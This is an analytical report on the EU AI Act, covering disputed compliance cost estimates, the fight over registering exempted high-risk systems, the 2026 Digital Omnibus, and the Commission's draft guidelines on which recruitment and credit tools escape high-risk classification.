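The European Commission left the cost of quality management systems out of its impact assessment. Its staff said that most companies making AI already had such a system and that including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That assumption is reasonable for a company like Siemens but doubtful for a small software start-up, and Renda and colleagues themselves expected smaller firms to be less likely to have one.

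In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson noted that the Commission had omitted some categories of cost, and they treated its impact assessment and the external supporting study as separate sources. DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) attributed the €319,000 to the Commission's "original impact assessment", but the figure comes from the supporting study and consists largely of costs that the Commission had deliberately excluded.

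The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, published a larger estimate. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

CEPS objected to the Center's use of its study. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), it called the €31 billion figure "grossly" exaggerated and said it apparently came from applying the 17% compliance cost to all AI investment, although most AI would not be high-risk and many companies already did some of the required work. The €400,000 figure was probably the €330,000 upper estimate for a 100-person company plus a year's maintenance, and only a company without a quality management system would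 pay all of it. CEPS accepted that reasonable researchers could dispute its own assumption that 10% of AI would be high-risk, for which the Commission had given a range of 5–15%.

According to ITIF, Mueller had said before CEPS published its criticism that the debate depended on how many systems would be high-risk. He was right that the total cost depends heavily on this number, but that does not justify calculating the cost as if every system were high-risk.

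DigitalEurope kept using the Center's numbers. Its director general wrote an article headlined *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), though the magazine's editors may have chosen the headline. In May 2026, DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) cited the Center as its source for the fall in investment but did not mention CEPS's criticism of the Center's report.

DigitalEurope also made its own error in the 2025 brief, which put the annual cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion, "assuming 10% of AI products are subject to it", and cited the 2021 study. That figure is the study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. Its estimate for the EU is €347–726 million, or about €1.5 billion at the upper end with conformity assessment included. On the same basis as the world figure, the EU cost would reach €3.3 billion only if about 45% of AI spending were high-risk.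 That share is within the range of appliedAI's survey, but above the 10% DigitalEurope said it had assumed. Bonefeld-Dahl repeated the €3.3 billion figure in March 2026 without stating the assumption.

### The €600,000 figure and Annex I

By 2026, DigitalEurope put a small company's initial costs at up to €600,000. Its source was Kilian, Jäck and Ebel's *European AI Standards* (2025), a study of technical standards based on interviews with 23 organisations. Bonefeld-Dahl's article reaches the total by adding €300,000 in annual operating costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. She does not say whether the operating costs already include staff. If they do, the total counts staff twice. The joint statement lists certification, staff and 10–20% of managers' time, but no separate €300,000. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the same research, puts annual compliance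 costs for smaller companies at about €200,000 or more.

The joint statement adds that companies would pay up to €150,000 a year after the first year, and presents this as part of the Commission's analysis. Renda and colleagues put ongoing audit and oversight at €71,400. DigitalEurope also says that compliance could cost smaller firms 30–40% of their profits, but does not state what profit it assumes.

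DigitalEurope used these figures in its campaign on Annex I, the list of product safety laws. Bonefeld-Dahl applied the €600,000 to a company making an AI tool for machinery, medical devices or a similar product. One of her examples was a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals triggered the safety barriers. It developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, then abandoned it after looking at the Act's requirements. Abandoning the camera was a real loss, but this is hardly a clear case of over-classification, because a camera that mistakes a person for an animal could get someone hurt.

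In May, DigitalEurope said that moving machinery to a different section of Annex I would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate first-year costs. A month earlier, its *Q&A* (2026) had defended such moves on the grounds that "all high-risk obligations remain". If they remain, manufacturers will still pay for much of the work, so the saving should be well below the full cost of compliance.

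Since the filter applies only to Annex III, none of these 2026 figures measures what it saves. The 2021 study allows a rough estimate for a 50-person firm whose system cost €170,000 to develop. If this is the firm's only high-risk system and it has no quality management system, an exemption would save about €174,000–260,000 in the first year. That includes the work of meeting the requirements but not outside audits. If the firm also sells another high-risk system, it needs the quality management system anyway, and the exemption would save only about €26,000–52,000. Either way, the firm would have to spend some of the saving on establishing and documenting that it qualifies.

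## Registration and the Commission's guidelines, 2025–2026

In 2023, DigitalEurope had proposed that exempted providers document their assessment. In 2025, it sought to remove their other main duty, registration in the EU database. By then it was arguing mostly about exempted providers' duties and much less about which systems should be exempt.

### The case against registration

DigitalEurope's *Digital simplification package*, published on 4 June 2025, asked the EU to abolish the registration of both high-risk and exempted AI systems in the EU and national databases. For exempted systems, it again proposed documentation on request instead.

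DigitalEurope argued that registration was an administrative burden and could cause confusion, because people might assume that any system in a database built for high-risk AI had to meet all the high-risk duties. It also said the database was a security risk, since it would gather sensitive uses of AI in one place, with some entries open to the public, where malicious actors could study them. Critical infrastructure systems go into national databases instead, which DigitalEurope expected to be a patchwork with uneven security.

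The confusion would be easy to fix without abolishing the registration duty, for example by stating at the top of the entry that the provider does not consider the system high-risk. DigitalEurope also overstated the duty when it wrote that providers had to register an exempted system "as if it were high-risk". Annex VIII of the Act has a separate, shorter list of what providers must submit for exempted systems.

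The security argument is more serious, but it mainly concerns high-risk systems. An attacker might well want to know which software monitors the pressure in a city's water pipes, but would probably gain little from learning that a company sells a tool for sorting CVs.

### The Commission's proposal and the €100 estimate

In the AI omnibus of 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to end registration only for exempted systems. The rules for these systems would then have been very close to those DigitalEurope had suggested during the trilogues.

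DigitalEurope welcomed the proposal in a paper of 16 February 2026 but still wanted to delete Articles 49 and 71 entirely. That would have abolished the database and ended registration for high-risk systems too, including the entries that public bodies must make when they use such systems.

Campaigners defended registration. On 11 February, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, announced a joint letter from 52 organisations and eight individuals. Several signatories, including AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory, had also opposed self-assessment in 2023. The letter, epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators*, argued that without registration, authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, and could not notice if, for instance, one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. It also argued that providers could opt out unseen and undercut more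 careful competitors, and that people affected by a system would not know there was an exemption to challenge.

The signatories then argued against the Commission using its own staff's estimate that registration would take no more than 2.5 working hours on average and cost €100 per company.

This estimate is a strong reply to the complaint about burden, for which DigitalEurope gave no figure. Even if the €100 applied to each system, a company with 50 exempted tools would pay €5,000, far less than a single exemption is likely to save it. But the estimate does not address the security argument or what is probably the larger burden on providers, the questions that a public entry invites from authorities, customers and campaigners. Such scrutiny is the main reason to require registration, though it also gives companies a reason to dislike it.

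### What the legislators kept

Parliament and the Council both rejected the Commission's proposal but shortened the registration entry. In April, EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026) objected that both wanted the entry to omit the countries where the system was on sale and the reason for the exemption.

The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, removed these two items from Annex VIII but kept registration, which it states "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* was very critical of the rest of the deal, but welcomed the survival of registration as the defeat of one of the Commission's worst proposals.

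An entry still names the provider, describes the system's purpose and identifies the filter condition the provider relies on, but it no longer summarises why the provider thinks the condition applies. This is a modest loss for authorities, because they can still identify the provider from the entry and demand the full assessment. The main gap in DigitalEurope's model of documentation on request was that authorities would not have known whom to ask. The public loses more. A rejected job applicant might find that the provider of the employer's CV software claims it performs a "narrow procedural task", but has no right under the filter's rules to see the provider's reasoning.

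The legislators also postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for Annex III systems, which would have applied from 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the power to bring the duties forward once standards and guidance were ready. DigitalEurope had asked for December 2027 and August 2028 as default dates, set in a separate, faster law to leave time to debate the other amendments properly. The legislators adopted those dates but did not pass a separate law.

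The later date gives companies more time to prepare and also exempts more systems. A system already on the market by then is free of the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A company that launches an applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to private employers without using the filter.

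### The shift to Annex I

In both papers, DigitalEurope's first recommendation on the substance of the Act concerned the product safety laws in Annex I, not registration. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B of that annex, such as cars and aircraft. DigitalEurope wanted the same treatment for products in Section A, such as machinery, medical devices and radio equipment.

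The legislators moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices and radio equipment in Section A. But they allowed the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a Section A law already gives equivalent protection.

One change to the product rules also affects Annex III. Parliament and the Council narrowed the definition of a safety component because the old one risked extending the high-risk category "beyond what is justified". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience does not qualify. DigitalEurope had asked for more detail on safety components in 2021, and in June 2025 it complained that officials were stretching the term to cover cybersecurity software.

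This is where the omnibus most clearly shows that the legislators accepted that the Act could classify too many systems as high-risk. Annex III also uses the term "safety component" for critical infrastructure, so a program that schedules gas repair crews only to save travel time is now easier to keep out of the high-risk category. Its classification is less clear if the provider also intends it to send crews to dangerous leaks first.

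### Four conditions and no general exemption

The omnibus did not settle how much the filter covers. The Commission was supposed to explain this in guidelines by 2 February 2026 but missed the deadline, and the delay helped to speed up the omnibus, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to start from them.

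In the draft guidelines, the European Commission calls the four conditions in Article 6(3) "exhaustive, but alternative". A provider needs to meet only one, but it cannot obtain an exemption by showing in some other way that its system is harmless. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) also describes the draft as offering no general exemption for low-risk systems. The Commission also wants each condition to be read narrowly, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

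Three months earlier, in a footnote to its February paper, DigitalEurope had described the filter more broadly. It wrote that the filter applies "in particular" where a system meets one of several conditions, the last being that it "does not materially affect decision-making outcomes". This makes the lack of material influence a separate ground for exemption, and "in particular" suggests that there may be others. DigitalEurope also referred to a "narrow" task where the Act requires a narrow procedural one, and to systems that "support" earlier human work where the Act requires them to improve the result of that work.

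DigitalEurope's reading appeared only in a footnote and may just have been a loose summary, but it resembles the test the group had proposed in 2023. The Commission has the better argument, because the Act empowers it to add conditions by delegated act, and that power would have little purpose if providers could already rely on unlisted conditions. The wording of Article 6(3) does give DigitalEurope's reading some support. It begins with the general idea of no significant risk and then provides that this applies "where any of the following conditions is fulfilled", not "only where".

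The Commission's reading does help providers in one respect, because meeting a condition is normally enough and they do not have to separately assess whether their system poses a significant risk. In 2021, DigitalEurope complained that providers often could not judge risks to fundamental rights. Under the draft, they mainly have to judge what task their system performs, which they know much better.

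### Human review does not create an exemption

DigitalEurope's 2023 test would have exempted a system if a person kept enough control over the decision. The European Commission rejects this approach. Human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within Annex III, and a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification simply by requiring a person to check the output. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

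Under the draft guidelines, giving someone a score is not a narrow procedural task, whatever the contract says. This addresses much of Estonia's 2022 objection that vendors could use contract terms to present a decisive score as background information. The Commission adds that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes those uses.

### How narrow each condition is

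A **narrow procedural task** includes changing the format of data or sorting it into fixed categories. A system may sort school applications by the year group applied for, or scan visa files and mark exact duplicates. It may not label documents as "useful" or "less useful", because that is already a judgement about the case.

A system that improves completed human work may make a decision clearer or flag contradictions in it. It may not propose a substantially different result, and the improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. A tool that finds an arithmetic error in a benefits decision should qualify, but one that also recalculates the award and replaces the old figure probably does not.

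The condition on **decision-making patterns** allows a system to do more, since its comparison may lead a person to reopen a finished assessment. But the system can only compare a decision with earlier ones, and cannot work out criteria from them and propose a new assessment. The person who reviews the case must reconsider all the evidence, not just approve the flag.

A **preparatory task** has to come before the assessment and provide only general input. Software that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions can qualify, but not if it recommends whether to grant the claim.

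A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Handling personal data does not by itself count as profiling, so a program can reformat CVs without losing the exemption.

The ban is harder to reconcile with the condition on patterns. The Act's example of that condition is a system that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. Yet the Commission treats a system as profiling recruiters if it evaluates their decisions and personal characteristics to find deviations from earlier hiring patterns. A tool that checks whether a named teacher has started grading more harshly also seems to evaluate that teacher's performance at work. The Commission's safest example uses anonymised data on past hiring, but a school that wants to correct unfair marks will usually need to know which teacher gave them.

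Providers also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless parts. If one module extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the vacancy and a third sorts the results, the Commission would assess all three together because the combination ranks applicants, even though the first module might be exempt by itself. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. A procedural function can still qualify for the filter if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case.

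That last requirement could cause trouble for companies that sell components. Another system almost always uses a CV converter's output, and the converter's provider may not know whether the customer will connect it to a ranking tool. The customer may take on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This protects the converter's seller to some extent, but not if the seller advertises the connection in its own instructions.

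### The recruitment and credit examples

The Commission's recruitment examples show where it would draw the line:

| Tool | Classification in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter, who can override the ranking | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the decision |
| Searches online profiles using a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk | It filters candidates |
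| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | It has a limited function and no material effect on selection |
| Checks professional accreditations against an official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Chooses the qualifications for the job itself | High-risk | It does more than a procedural task |
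| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Its purpose is purely logistical |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Outside Annex III | It does not recruit or select anyone |

Most of these results are sensible, and they show that the filter can remove a fair number of harmless tools from the high-risk category. But some of the distinctions are narrow. A recruiter who searches the CV database for people with five years' experience gets something much like the shortlist from the sourcing tool. The difference may be that the recruiter does the filtering in one case and the AI does it in the other, and that distinction will be hard to maintain as search functions improve.

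The examples also give DigitalEurope's complaint about over-classification some support. The European Commission places even a tool that emails acknowledgements to job applicants within Annex III and then exempts it through the filter, so its provider must write an assessment and register the tool. The provider of the software that checks job advertisements has to do neither, although the wording of an advertisement affects who applies more than an acknowledgement affects who gets the job. Leaving the email tool out of Annex III would have avoided some unnecessary paperwork.

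The draft gives no examples of credit-scoring systems that qualify for the filter. This is not surprising, since assessing whether a person is likely to repay a loan is a standard case of profiling. The Commission instead limits the category by interpreting the Annex III entry to exclude systems that only value collateral, detect financial fraud or help customers fill in an application.

It also leaves out credit assessments for services it classes as non-essential, such as premium credit cards and loans for leisure or travel. A system can therefore profile a borrower in detail without being high-risk, because it falls outside Annex III and does not need the filter. This is closer to DigitalEurope's 2021 request for more precise entries than to its later proposals for a general test. However, the provider has to show that the system is intended solely for non-essential services, so a scoring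 model that a bank develops for both holiday loans and mortgages is high-risk.
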